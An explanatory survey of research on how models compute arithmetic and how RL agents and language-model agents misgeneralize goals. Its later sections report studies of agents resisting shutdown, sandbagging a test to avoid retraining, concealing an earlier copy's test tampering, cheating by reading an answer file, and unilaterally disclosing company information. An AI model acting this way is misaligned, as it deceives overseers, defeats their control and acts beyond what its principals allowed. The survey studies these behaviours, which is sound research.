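The same "6 plus 9" feature was active in text that did not look like arithmetic. In a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, the model predicted the year of publication, 1995, which is the sum of 36 and 1959, the year before the journal was founded. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for "9 plus 9", the prediction changed to 1998. This is strong evidence that the feature controls the last digit.

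When asked how it had added 36 and 59, the model described the method taught in school, which is to add the ones, carry the 1 and add the tens. The researchers had traced a different method inside the model. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data, and learned to add by a separate process. A model's own account is therefore poor evidence of its strategy, even when the model has no apparent reason to mislead.

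Errors might not have revealed the two paths either. If the rough estimate had come out at 88, the nearest number ending in 5 would have been 85, which is also the answer a pupil gets by forgetting to carry the 1. One could distinguish the two explanations with sums that need no carry, such as 31 + 54 = 85. The pupil would have no carry to forget, but a model with two paths could still answer 75 or 95. The errors of exactly 10 and 100 that Levy and Geva found are the kind two paths would produce, with the last digit right and the size wrong, but they came from a different model and longer sums.

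Wen and colleagues' carry potential also resembles the rough path. In both accounts, the model estimates the size of part of the sum instead of working through the columns from the right. The error curve in Qwen3-4B had suggested such an estimate, but it could not have shown whether a separate path handles the last digit.

### Wrong digits that keep their parity

For multiplication, researchers so far have an unusual pattern of errors but no evidence from inside the models. In *Close enough?* (October 2026), Bolton, Tilaye and Day gave 16,991 multiplication problems to five small open models. They first tried the noisy quantization model on Qwen3.5-2B's products of two-digit numbers, but it fitted the errors worse than a horizontal line would have (R² = −1.74).

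Bolton and colleagues think the reason is that multiplication combines several partial products. The carry potential stays below 3 when a model adds three numbers, but it reaches 17 in 99 × 99. Their test assumed the same amount of noise at every potential. Noise that grew with the potential might fit better, so the result does not rule out every kind of noisy carry.

The wrong digits instead tended to have the right parity. For example, 34 × 27 is 918, so a wrong answer of 938 keeps the tens digit odd, while 928 makes it even. Of Qwen3.5-2B's 3,542 wrong tens digits, 92.7% had the same parity as the correct digit. A random wrong digit would match 44.4% of the time, because four of the nine other digits share the correct digit's parity. The units digits kept their parity almost as often, but this is less surprising because three-quarters of the products were even and the model mostly wrote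 even digits there. In the two highest columns, most errors were one too high or too low.

| Model | Wrong tens digits with the right parity | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-2B | 92.7% | 56.4% |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 69.5% | 60.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 67.9% | 50.4% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 45.2% | 25.0% |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 44.0% | 28.8% |

The smaller Qwen3.5 model was more accurate than the larger one but showed a much weaker pattern. The Llama and Gemma models did not show the pattern at all, but they were also much less accurate, so they may often have been guessing. Tokenization is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Gemma also tokenizes numbers one digit at a time, and putting spaces between the digits did not produce the pattern in Llama.

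Bolton and colleagues suggest that Qwen3.5-2B tracks parity more reliably than the exact digit. Feucht and colleagues show that a network can handle parity separately. Two of their 28 neurons do so. One responds when an even number is added to an odd one, and the other responds when both numbers are even. Removing only these two shifted probability from the correct answer to its neighbours, which have the wrong parity. If the parity neurons kept working while the others failed, the errors should look more like Qwen3.5-2B's.

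But those neurons are in a Llama model, and Llama is one of the families without the pattern. Neurons for parity in addition evidently don't guarantee that multiplication errors will preserve parity, at least in a smaller model of the same family. The parity of the tens digit also changes only every ten numbers, so a circle of period 2, which tracks the parity of the whole product, could not represent it. A circle of period 20 could, or Qwen3.5-2B might track each digit's parity as it writes the digit.

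Bolton and colleagues propose looking inside the model next. If they are right, a probe should still be able to read the parity of the tens digit when the model gets that digit wrong. Replacing that parity information with the same kind from another problem should then turn even digits into odd ones.

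## Game-playing agents that learned the wrong goal

A game-playing agent can fail by skillfully pursuing the wrong goal, whereas a language model that writes 938 for 34 × 27 has failed at multiplication. Several research groups have deliberately trained such agents in games simple enough that the researchers know exactly what the training rewarded. The agents learn by *reinforcement learning*, in which they try actions and a training algorithm adjusts their networks to make actions that lead to reward more likely.

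### The coin at the end of the level

CoinRun is a simple platform game. The agent starts on the left, dodges enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward of 10 for reaching a coin, which is the only reward in the game. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. A program generated the levels with varying layouts, so the agents could not succeed by memorising a few routes.

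The researchers then put the coin in random places that the agents could reach. The agents still crossed the levels competently, but they generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end.

An agent that ignores the coin will sometimes run into it by accident. The researchers calculated how often such an agent would miss the coin. Their agents missed it slightly less often, so the coin may have had a weak influence on them.

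Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels made the agents pursue it far more often, and more randomization strengthened the effect. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) repeated the experiment with coins spread over the rightmost 20% of each level, and the agents then followed the coin wherever it was. The networks could evidently learn to pursue the coin, but the original levels did not require it.

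### Competent and clumsy failures

An agent in an unfamiliar situation can also fail because its skills no longer work. In a talk about the research, Langosco and colleagues gave the example of changing the contrast of the picture the agent sees. An agent that fails this way tends to die, get stuck or wander. Crossing a CoinRun level takes a long series of well-timed moves, which random errors would hardly ever produce, let alone with the same end point level after level. An agent that keeps crossing levels and ending in the same place must still be able to play, so it is more likely pursuing something other than the coin.

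Langosco and colleagues turned this reasoning into a calculation. They ask how probable the agent's path τ would be if it were pursuing some goal, averaged over all the goals R it might have:

p(τ, if an agent) = Σ p(τ given R) × prior probability of R

They make the same calculation for "devices", which follow a fixed rule without pursuing a goal. Goal misgeneralization occurs when the reward is low but the paths are, on average, more probable for an agent than for a device. They tried this in a small grid where any open square could be the goal. The middle columns of the table give the negative logarithm of each probability, so a smaller number means a more probable path.

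| What happened in the grid | As an agent | As a device | Probability of an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the goal wherever it was | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |
| Went to where the goal used to be | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Got stuck when the start moved | 72 | 69 | 0.07 |

By this calculation, the misdirected path is as clearly goal-directed as the successful one. But the calculation is hard to apply to a real game because someone has to list the possible goals and assign each a probability. In CoinRun, the researchers inferred the goal by watching the agent and testing specific alternatives.

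It is less safe to infer from a poor score that a model has lost a skill. In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) gave a small language model two personas. "Alice" answered questions labelled A and refused those labelled B, and "Bob" did the opposite. At first the model used each persona about half the time. They then rewarded correct answers to questions labelled A. Accuracy on those questions rose from 40% to 63%, while accuracy on identical questions labelled B fell from 40% to zero.

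A tester who saw only the questions labelled B might conclude that the model could not answer them, when training had only made it always respond as Alice. The researchers built this behaviour in deliberately, so the result doesn't show how often it arises naturally. Still, a tester should look for conditions under which the skill returns before attributing a failure to lost skill.

### To the wall, or just to the right

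The CoinRun agent's behaviour fits at least two wrong goals: moving right and reaching the wall at the end. Two parts of the agent's network could help to show which one it learned. The *actor* chooses the moves, and the *critic* estimates how much reward is still to come. During training, the critic's estimates guide changes to the actor.

Langosco and colleagues compared the critic's estimates for 950 images from different stages of a level, with and without a visible coin. The estimates were much higher at the end of the level, and the coin made no noticeable difference. A map of the pixels that most influenced the critic highlighted the end wall at least as strongly as the coin. The critic had apparently learned to associate reward with the wall.

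The researchers then made the wall permeable. An agent trying to reach the wall should stop there, while one trying to move right should go through. The agent went through all 114 times it reached the wall, even though the critic's estimate was highest just before the wall. Someone who looked only at the critic would have predicted the wrong behaviour.

"Move right" may still be too specific a description of the agent's goal. The agent always started on the left, so moving right also took it away from its starting point. Starting it at the right-hand end would distinguish the two explanations.

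### Keys and chests

Langosco and colleagues also tested a maze containing keys and chests. The agent earned a reward for each chest it opened, and each opening used up one key. In training the maze had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful, while in the test it had twice as many keys as chests.

The agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless. The researchers suggest that it had learned to collect as many keys as possible and visit chests occasionally. In training, this would have earned nearly as much reward as pursuing chests. Keys may also have been easier to learn about, since the agent came across them earlier and more often than it opened chests.

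Another possibility is that the agent's only goal was to open chests, but it lacked the skill to tell when it had enough keys. However, the agent sometimes spent the rest of an episode trying to reach the pictures of the keys it was holding, which the game displays in the top right corner of the screen, while chests remained unopened. An agent that had only miscounted should have used its keys to open those chests.

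### A maze agent that sometimes went for the cheese

In a third game, the agent has to find cheese in a maze. Langosco and colleagues trained it with the cheese always in the top right corner, and it kept going there when the cheese was elsewhere. They then trained other agents with the cheese anywhere in a region around that corner. Agents trained with larger regions found randomly placed cheese more often, but they still relied on location until the region was quite large. This reliance is harder to explain than the CoinRun result, because going to the corner no longer always led to the cheese in training.

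Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied one of these agents in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*. During training, the cheese was somewhere in a 5-by-5-square region in one corner of the maze. They then tested the agent in about 5,000 mazes where the routes to the cheese and the corner separated. It reached the cheese in 71.4% of them, so neither seeking the corner nor seeking the cheese describes its behavior well.

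Three distances in the maze predicted with 82.4% accuracy whether the agent would reach the cheese. One was the straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese, which mattered even after the researchers accounted for the length of the route. The agent was more likely to go for cheese that was close in a straight line, even if the route was long. Mini and colleagues conclude that the agent had several goals and its surroundings influenced which one it followed.

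They then looked for activations in the network that tracked the cheese's location. About halfway through, the network has 128 channels, each a 16 by 16 grid of activations that roughly corresponds to a map of the maze. In 11 of these channels, the active region moved when the cheese moved.

To test whether the agent used these channels, the researchers replaced the channels' activations with ones from another maze. The agent's most likely move at the fork changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore influence the agent mainly by carrying information about the cheese's position, though they seem to carry a little other information too.

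One intervention changed a single activation out of 32,768. Setting it to a high value often made the agent walk to the corresponding part of the maze and ignore the real cheese, which is strong evidence that the activation's channel helps to steer the agent. However, some locations were hard to target, especially those far from the usual route to the corner. Editing all 11 channels worked slightly better than editing one, but moving the real cheese worked better still, so other parts of the network must also track the cheese's location.

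The agent's tendency to go to the corner was harder to study. Adding a pattern of activations associated with the corner made the agent more likely to go there, but subtracting it didn't make the agent less likely to. Mini and colleagues had found part of the mechanism for pursuing cheese, but not one that explained why the agent so often pursued the corner instead.

### A colour preference that depended on luck

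Even when an agent clearly prefers one object to another, it can be hard to tell which feature it prefers. Langosco and colleagues trained agents to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered them a yellow gem and a red line. The agents chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, which looks like a preference for colour over shape.

In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) found that the game shrinks each image before the agent sees it, which made lines disappear about half the time and gems only about a fifth of the time. They redrew the objects, simplified the maze and trained more than 1,000 agents. Most agents still chose the yellow gem over a red line, but many chose the line when it was green.

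The way a computer stores colour explains this result. The agent receives separate red, green and blue images, and a yellow object appears in both the red and the green ones, so an agent can find a yellow line by looking at only one of them. An agent that learned to use the green image would respond to a green line but not to a red one. A preference for yellow or for lines would not explain this difference.

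Which image an agent used depended on the random seed, the number that determines the network's starting weights and which levels it trains on. When agents chose between a red line and a green line on a black background, they split roughly evenly, and many had no strong preference. An agent's choice between red and green lines explained 56% of the variation in how strongly it preferred the yellow gem to the red line, so colour channels account for much, but not all, of the original result.

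One outlier among 512 agents trained to find a white line strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line, but was still highly capable. Its training differed from that of the other 511 only in the random seed, so a conclusion about one agent may not apply to another trained the same way.

### Choices between 276 pairs of objects

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tested preferences much more systematically. They trained agents to find one object in an 8-by-8 maze. The object was a black, red or blue cross, diamond, plus or ring, which gives 12 possibilities. Twelve agents had one stage of training, and 96 had a second stage with another goal. Another 190 trained with a second object in the maze that earned no reward, for a total of 298 agents.

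For the tests, the researchers added one new colour and two new shapes, making 24 objects and 276 pairs. Each agent faced each pair in 100 mazes, and the researchers recorded which object it reached first, if either. Training had rewarded only one object at a time, so it did not determine how an agent should choose between two unfamiliar ones.

To see whether the choices were consistent, Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent. The probability that the agent chooses A over B depends on the difference between their scores:

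P(A over B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−(score of A − score of B)))

Suppose an agent reaches a red cross first in 88 mazes out of 100 and a blue ring first in the other 12. The red cross's score is then higher by ln(88 ÷ 12), or about 2 points. If the agent also chooses the blue ring over a black plus 88 times out of 100, the red cross should score about 4 points more than the black plus, and the agent should choose the red cross over the black plus about 98 times out of 100. If it preferred the black plus to the red cross, its preferences would form a cycle that no set of scores could fit.

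Brown and Young calculated each agent's scores from three-quarters of its pairs and used them to predict the rest. Excluding near-ties, the scores predicted the more popular object in 89.7% of the held-out pairs, so the agents' preferences were mostly consistent, even for objects they had never seen in training. Consistency alone doesn't show that an agent represents a goal, since a network that just moved towards certain colours and outlines would also be consistent.

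Shape generally influenced the agents more than colour. Crosses had the strongest effect and black, the colour of the maze walls, had the weakest. But an agent trained on red diamonds strongly preferred red objects and only weakly preferred diamonds, and the yellow-line experiment also appeared to show a preference for colour. The two experiments used different objects, colours and image sizes, so neither supports a general rule about whether agents prefer colour or shape.

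Early goals often survived later training. An agent trained first on blue diamonds and then on red crosses still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds, even though the second stage had rewarded neither. If the two goals shared a feature, the agent relied more on that feature and learned less about the new feature. An agent trained on red diamonds and then on red crosses valued red more than before, but valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on red crosses. Reversing the order of two goals that shared a feature could therefore change the result considerably.

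A success test would have missed most of this. Some agents did well at the start of the second stage because they already pursued a feature of the new goal. Their training scores would not show which feature they were using.

### Predicting a preference from training history

Brown and Young also tried to predict the agents' preferences from their training alone. In their model, the value of an object is the sum of the values of its features. Training on an object raises its value to a target, and the features share whatever increase is needed. If two features are equally easy to learn and unrelated to each other, the rule is

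new value of each feature = old value + (target − object's current value) ÷ 2

Suppose the target is 2 and every feature starts at 0. Training on red crosses then gives 1 to red and 1 to cross. If the agent has already learned about red diamonds, red is already worth 1, so a red cross starts at 1. Red and cross then each gain half of the remaining 1. The table applies the same rule to other training histories.

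| Training | Red | Blue | Cross | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 1.5 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Blue diamond, then red cross | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The rule reproduces the main findings. Diamonds keep their value after training switches to crosses, the value of a shared colour increases, and training order matters only when the goals have something in common.

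The full model also allows some features to be easier to learn than others, and lets training on one feature affect another. If φ lists an object's features, w holds the ten learned quantities, and the matrix S describes how easily features are learned and how they interact, the object's value is v = φ·Sw. Training to completion without a second object changes w to

w + ((1/τ − v) ÷ ‖Sᵀφ‖²) × Sᵀφ

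The target value is 1/τ. The fitted τ was 0.698, so the target is about 1.43, which corresponds to reaching the goal about 81% of the time.

The rule closely resembles the Rescorla–Wagner model of associative learning. In that model, an animal learns in proportion to its surprise, the difference between the reward it gets and the reward it expected from all the cues present. Suppose a rat has learned that a light predicts food, and the experimenter then adds a tone to the light. The rat learns little about the tone because it already expects the food. Psychologists call this blocking, and the agent that learned little about crosses after training on red diamonds is a similar case. The Rescorla–Wagner model also predicts overshadowing, in which an animal learns less about a weak cue when it appears with a more conspicuous one.

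With 57 fitted numbers shared by all 298 agents, the model predicted the preferred object in 87.7% of cases. This fell to 79.0% when Brown and Young compared only the two objects, ignoring how often agents reached neither. These figures are not directly comparable with the 89.7%, which came from scores fitted to each agent's own choices. A version given only the final goal was right in 77.3% of cases, compared with 87.7% for the full model, so earlier training clearly matters. A version given both goals but not their order reached 87.1%, so order made little difference on average.

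The model also predicted two-stage agents better than chance, although the researchers had fitted it only to one-stage agents, so it does more than summarize the data. But they trained only one agent, from one random seed, for each kind of training. Since seeds made such a difference with the yellow line, patterns across many agents are more trustworthy than individual examples.

### Always answer A

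Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026), in *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, ran an experiment similar to CoinRun with language models. They turned school mathematics problems into multiple-choice questions and trained models by reinforcement learning to choose the correct answer. In one version of the training, the correct answer was always option A, and in the other, they shuffled the options. They then tested both kinds of model on 135 new questions with shuffled options.

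Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, scored about 67% after the shuffled training and 26% after the training with A always correct. Guessing would score 25%. After the second training, the model chose A 99% of the time, so its low score doesn't show that it lost mathematical ability. Larger Qwen2.5 models mostly avoided this shortcut, but a Llama model with 8 billion parameters did not, so size alone doesn't determine which models are vulnerable.

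The models also wrote out their reasoning, which gave the researchers a second way to check whether the models had lost skill. A model might calculate the right number, find that it matched option C, and choose A anyway. According to another language model acting as a judge, Qwen2.5-3B's reasoning supported the correct answer while its choice was wrong on 66% of the questions. A stricter check, based only on the last number in the reasoning, gave 19%. The exact rate is uncertain, but the model could still solve many of the problems it answered incorrectly.

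"Choose A" sounds more like a habit than a goal, much like the turn that rats learned in the cross-shaped maze, but it carried over to other subjects. On 50 general-knowledge questions, Qwen2.5-1.5B went from choosing A 27% of the time to 77%. When given a choice between a harmful action and honest work, it chose the harmful action 84% of the time when that was option A and never when it was option B. If the harmful action had always been option A, someone might have concluded that the model had learned to prefer harm.

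Mishra and colleagues then trained the models for another 200 steps with shuffled options. Some recovered, but two of the Qwen2.5-1.5B models still chose A on about 84% of the general-knowledge questions. As with Brown and Young's agents, later training did not fully remove what the models had learned earlier.

### Goals that behaviour cannot separate

In all these experiments, the researchers could find the wrong goal because they had a test in which it led to different behaviour from the intended goal. No amount of testing on the original CoinRun levels would have revealed it, because "get the coin" and "go right" lead to the same moves there.

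Researchers have studied this problem formally in *inverse reinforcement learning*, which tries to work out a reward from behaviour. According to Langosco and colleagues, in a 2016 analysis Amin and Singh distinguished two reasons why a reward may be impossible to identify. The first is that some rewards make the same actions best in every situation. Multiplying every reward by ten, for instance, doesn't change which action is best. The second is that some rewards make the same actions best only in the situations observed so far, as with the coin and the end of the level. Behaviour in new situations could distinguish these.

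*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) defines this second case precisely. A training environment has *goal-environment ambiguity* between two goals if the same strategies are optimal for both under every condition used in training. The paper proves that if a training method could produce any of the agents that are fully capable in such an environment, it could produce one that pursues the wrong goal elsewhere. The proof doesn't show that this is inevitable or how likely it is. Real training methods favour some solutions over others, and may favour the right one.

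Training cannot correct the choice if both goals earn the same reward. Barzdukas and colleagues prove a related result for a simplified model that mixes several fixed strategies. In this model, training eliminates the strategies that earn less, but among those that tie for the highest reward, it increases the lead of whichever was more common at the start.

An agent can learn the wrong goal even if training partly distinguishes it from the right one. In the keys-and-chests maze, the two goals could lead to slightly different behaviour in training, and some agents in the cheese maze went to the corner although this didn't always lead to the cheese. An agent may learn a wrong goal that earns nearly as much reward as the right one, especially if the wrong goal is easier to learn.

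The same limit applies to testing. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) expresses it in bits, the unit of information. If a hundred possible goals lead to only two different behaviours, watching the agent can reveal at most one bit, but identifying one of a hundred equally likely goals takes about 6.6. Watching for longer helps only if the agent enters a situation where more of the goals lead to different behaviour.

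### Finding the right test without suspecting the goal

Langosco and colleagues moved the coin because they already thought the agent might confuse it with the end of the level. Testers of a new system may have no such suspicion, but they can start by looking for anything that stayed constant in training. By counting the answers, a tester would have found that every correct one was A, without having to guess what the model might learn from it. A richer environment has far too many constants to test every combination, and some, such as the separate colour channels, are easy to overlook.

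Researchers can also search for situations with high *regret*, the difference between the best possible reward and the agent's reward. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) shows how much the choice of level matters in the keys-and-chests maze. In most levels with 3 keys and 10 chests, an agent that values keys is hard to tell from one that wants only chests. With 10 keys and 3 chests, the difference is usually visible because the agent that values keys makes long detours. A search for high regret could find these levels even if no one suspected that keys were the problem. It would also find levels that were too hard for the agent, so someone would still have to check whether the failures were competent or clumsy.

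Another option is to train several copies of an agent and look for situations where they behave differently. Ramanauskas and Şimşek's agents all learned to find a yellow line, but some preferred a green line to a yellow gem and others preferred the gem. This difference led the researchers to look at the colour channels. The method would probably have failed for CoinRun, where agents trained from different seeds consistently went to the end of the level. With only a few copies, it would also probably miss a rare case like the one agent in 512.

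Agents can sometimes learn from new situations even if nobody tells them the right answer. *CoinRun* (2023), a paper named after the game, reports that an agent learned the correct goal after it continued learning, without reward, on levels where the coin was not at the end. The agent still needed such levels, but nobody had to know in advance that the coin's position was the important difference.

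People may not need a separating test if they can read an agent's strategy directly. In *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent*, Marton (2026) trained agents whose strategy is a decision tree, a series of if-then rules, and the rules showed a misgeneralised goal. The networks in the other experiments have millions of parameters and no such rules. Mini and colleagues found the channels that tracked the cheese, but they already knew to look for cheese.

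Even after finding a situation where the two goals lead to different behaviour, testers must be able to tell which behaviour is right. This is easy when the intended goal is to reach a coin. Friedl and colleagues describe a harder case, in which a human engineer trains a model to judge whether computer code is correct. The model might learn to do that, or it might learn to report what the engineer would think. Both earn the same reward if the engineer makes no mistakes during training. Their answers differ only when the code has a fault the engineer cannot detect, and the engineer would then mark the correct answer wrong.

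## Language-model agents: changing the situation to find the motive

The researchers who moved the coin in CoinRun knew exactly what training had rewarded. But a language-model agent can read files, run commands and send emails, and nobody can list all the goals its training might have given it. Suppose a company finds that its coding agent has put a bug in the program that monitors it. The agent may have misunderstood the code, read its instructions in a way nobody intended, or tried to escape oversight. Clearer instructions might fix the first two problems, but an agent trying to escape oversight would probably look for another way.

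*Model forensics* means investigating why a model did something worrying. Aditya Singh and Gerson Kroiz published case studies in 2026, with Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda as advisers. They form hypotheses by reading many runs in full, including the reasoning the model writes before it acts. They then test these hypotheses with *counterfactual edits*, each of which changes one feature of a prompt or environment to see whether the behaviour depends on it.

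### The funding email

In one scenario, an agent is asked to improve an email asking investors to fund a company in Myanmar. A legal review in the company's files shows that its main customer is a government agency that uses the product to monitor an ethnic minority. The agent can improve the email, refuse, or tell the investors what it has found. Kimi K2.5, an open model, told the investors in 65% of runs, while DeepSeek V3.2 never did.

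When the researchers replaced the surveillance with content that raised no concerns, Kimi K2.5's rate fell to zero, so the model was not simply adding warnings to every email. In its reasoning, it mentioned human rights, the law, the investors' interests and the company's reputation. It also noted that it was working in an automated process that people rarely checked. The lack of checking could lead the model to act on its concerns instead of leaving them to a person, though that isn't a motive for disclosure. The researchers tested each idea with an edit.

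| Edit | Runs with disclosure |
|---|---|
| None | 65% |
| Disclosure would probably ruin the company | 57% |
| A legal assessment finds the work lawful | 56% |
| The investors face no financial risk | 54% |
| No mention of the automated process | 51% |
| The product monitors vehicles instead of people | 35% |
| Several factors removed together | about 3% |

Removing the ethical problem had the largest effect, about twice the next largest. But the model still disclosed in 35% of runs, so ethical concern cannot be the only cause. Protecting the company was probably not an important motive, because a model with that aim should have stopped disclosing when it learned that doing so would ruin the company.

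The rate also depended heavily on who would receive the email.

| Recipient | Runs with disclosure |
|---|---|
| The company's board | 88% |
| New investors | 65% |
| A company considering a takeover | 56% |
| A reporter | 29% |
| A licensing regulator | 23% |
| Readers of an internal newsletter | 16% |
| Landlords | 11% |

A model that objected only to the surveillance should have told the regulator at least as readily as the investors. Aditya and Gerson conclude that Kimi K2.5 was partly protecting people who might lose money by acting on incomplete information. Some of the variation may instead reflect what seems relevant in each email, since landlords have little reason to hear about a company's customers, but relevance doesn't explain the low rate for the regulator.

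### Why the country seemed not to matter

Moving the company from Myanmar to Sweden made little difference at first. It had a clear effect only after the researchers removed stronger reasons for disclosure, including signs that the company had misled investors.

| Version of the scenario | Myanmar | Sweden | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 65% | 59% | 6 points |
| Several strong factors removed | 18% | 13% | 5 points |
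| Signs of misleading investors also removed | 19% | 3% | 16 points |

A simple model shows how a strong factor can hide a weaker one. Suppose that the country would trigger disclosure by itself in a fraction c of runs, that the other reasons would do so in a fraction q, and that they work independently. Then

disclosure rate = 1 − (1 − q)(1 − c)

The country therefore adds c(1 − q) to the rate. In the bottom row q is 0.03, which makes c about 0.165. In the original scenario q is 0.59, so most of the runs in which the country would have triggered disclosure ended in disclosure anyway. A factor of the same strength should add only about 7 points there, close to the 6 observed.

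The middle row doesn't fit the formula, which predicts a difference of 14 points, while the researchers observed 5. The country and the signs of misleading investors seem to be substitutes. Removing those signs made no real difference when the company was in Myanmar, but reduced the rate from 13% to 3% when it was in Sweden. Testing each factor separately could therefore have made both look unimportant. Habit hid the place memory of Packard and McGaugh's rats in much the same way.

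### DeepSeek R1 and the note from an earlier copy

In another scenario, an agent takes an easy mathematics test and then has to report anything suspicious. It finds a note, supposedly written by an earlier copy of the same model, explaining that the copy had replaced the original hard questions so that the model could not be accurately assessed for use in autonomous weapons. DeepSeek R1 hid this in 46.9% of runs.

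R1 might have been objecting to the weapons, but in its reasoning it often remarked that it was the same model as the note's author and should act consistently with it. To separate these explanations, Aditya and Gerson changed the author to a whistleblowing employee and kept the reason for the tampering the same. R1's rate of concealment fell to 7.4%, while other models' rates fell by half at most.

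R1 doubted the note slightly less when it came from an earlier copy of R1 than when it came from the employee, but the difference (12.2% of runs versus 16.6%) is too small to explain the result. R1 also understood what it was supposed to report. When the earlier copy had tampered with the test for fun, R1 concealed the tampering in only 1 of 86 runs.

The researchers also intervened in R1's reasoning by discarding any sentence that relied on the author's identity and having the model generate another. Concealment fell to 33.0%, so these sentences affected the decision. Changing the author reduced concealment much more, which suggests that the author's identity also influenced R1 in ways this method didn't remove.

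R1's consistency also depended on encouragement. Removing the note's last line, "I hope you understand why I did this", greatly reduced concealment. Aditya and Gerson acknowledge they don't know exactly what "consistency" means for R1. They are even less sure about DeepSeek V3.2, whose response depended on particular combinations of author and reason, and they doubt they could predict its response to a new combination.

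### The dispute over shutdown

Some agents interfere with attempts to switch them off, which looks like self-preservation. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026) reports more than 100,000 trials that the research group Palisade ran with thirteen models. Several models, including Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes disabled a shutdown mechanism to finish a simple task. Some did so in up to 97% of trials despite an explicit instruction not to interfere. The wording of the instruction affected the results, and models obeyed it less often when it was in the system prompt, where developers usually put general rules, than when it was in the user's message.

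A model whose only goal was to finish its task would also resist a shutdown that interrupted it. A team at Google DeepMind examined this possibility with Gemini 2.5 Pro in a similar set-up, where a shutdown would stop the model partway through some mathematics problems. They ran each version of the set-up 1,000 times.

| Situation | Complied immediately |
|---|---|
| No advance instruction about shutdown | 7% |
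| Advance instruction to allow shutdown | 84% |
| Allowing shutdown takes priority over all other instructions | 100% |
| The same, but a newer model will replace this one | 100% |
| Shutdown comes after the task, with no instruction about priority | 100% |

The team counted anything except immediate compliance as a failure, including an attempt by Gemini to save its answers first, whereas Palisade counted only successful sabotage. Gemini's 7% compliance rate therefore doesn't mean that it sabotaged the other 93% of runs. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied every time under the clarified instructions. Even with zero failures in 1,000 runs, the true failure rate could be up to about 0.3%.

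The two explanations predict different results in the bottom row. A model that valued its own survival should also resist after finishing its task, whereas a model that cared only about the task would have no reason to.

Palisade had also tried clearer instructions, which reduced resistance but did not eliminate it. The Google DeepMind team tested Palisade's wording in its own set-up and found it less effective than the team's wording. The team concluded that the models were mostly responding to unclear priorities, and that the set-up provided little evidence for or against a weak preference for survival.

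Critics accepted the results but disputed what they proved. Gemini had worked out that a shutdown would prevent it from finishing its task, and had acted on that. This reasoning worries many safety researchers because staying switched on helps with almost any goal. In the critics' view, Gemini's compliance after the clarification shows only that an explicit instruction outweighed the reasoning, and developers can't write an instruction for every harmful action that might help a model complete a task.

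Defenders of the team's conclusion replied that a goal that comes from the prompt differs greatly from one that a model carries between situations. They argued that developers can control the first kind if a plainly worded rule reliably overrides it. The critics answered that a model doesn't need a lasting goal to be dangerous, since it could work out the advantages of avoiding shutdown again in each task.

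The experiments are therefore evidence against these models having a survival drive strong enough to override clear instructions, but they don't show that the models will generally avoid harmful shortcuts. A broader instruction, such as to follow the user's intentions, would test that better. One critic predicted that such an instruction would fail to stop the resistance. Another useful experiment would be to give a model its goal through further training, rather than in the prompt, and check whether clarification still worked.

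### Edits that change the wrong thing

In a companion post, Gerson and Aditya describe models that seemed to fail a test deliberately to protect themselves. The models read that a score above 50% on an arithmetic test would prevent their release and lead to retraining that removed some of their abilities. DeepSeek R1 scored 50% or less in 60.5% of runs, and o3 did so in 31.6%. R1's reasoning suggested that it often thought the user wanted a low score. After edits to make the user's intention clearer, the rates fell to 4.2% and 0%.

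Gerson and Aditya conclude that confusion explains the low scores. However, the edits also removed a sentence about deployment, lengthened the document and moved the threat to a list of passages marked as removed from the document. Despite a note that the policy still applied, a model might have overlooked the threat or taken it less seriously. In either case, a model protecting itself would also have scored better. A second version left the threat in the main text under an instruction to ignore it, and R1's rate was similar, at 6.5%. This makes confusion more plausible, although the second version also lacked the deployment sentence and was longer than the original.

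An edit can also fail to change what it was meant to change. When the researchers only added a sentence saying they wanted to measure the model's maximum ability, R1 still scored 50% or less in 34.9% of runs. Its reasoning took the sentence into account but treated the threat as more important. Someone who looked only at the scores might have wrongly rejected confusion as an explanation.

Changing the situation can also have side effects that hide the effect being tested. In a number-guessing game, Kimi K2 Thinking cheated in 76.8% of runs by reading a file that contained the answer. When Aditya and Gerson presented the game as casual instead of as a serious assessment, cheating fell to 56.5%. But the model also became more likely to treat the game as a puzzle with a hidden trick, which probably encouraged cheating. The seriousness of the assessment may therefore have mattered more than the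 20-point drop suggests.

Aditya and Gerson recommend aiming several different edits at the same factor, and reading the model's reasoning afterwards to see what each edit changed.

### What models give as their reasons

That check can mislead because a model's stated reasons may not reflect its motives. When Kimi K2.5 had to justify its changes to the funding email, it nearly always mentioned protecting investors and obeying the law. It mentioned ethics less often, in 84% of cases, although removing the ethical problem had the largest effect on its behaviour. When it had to rank its motives, it most often put human rights first, which was more consistent with that effect.

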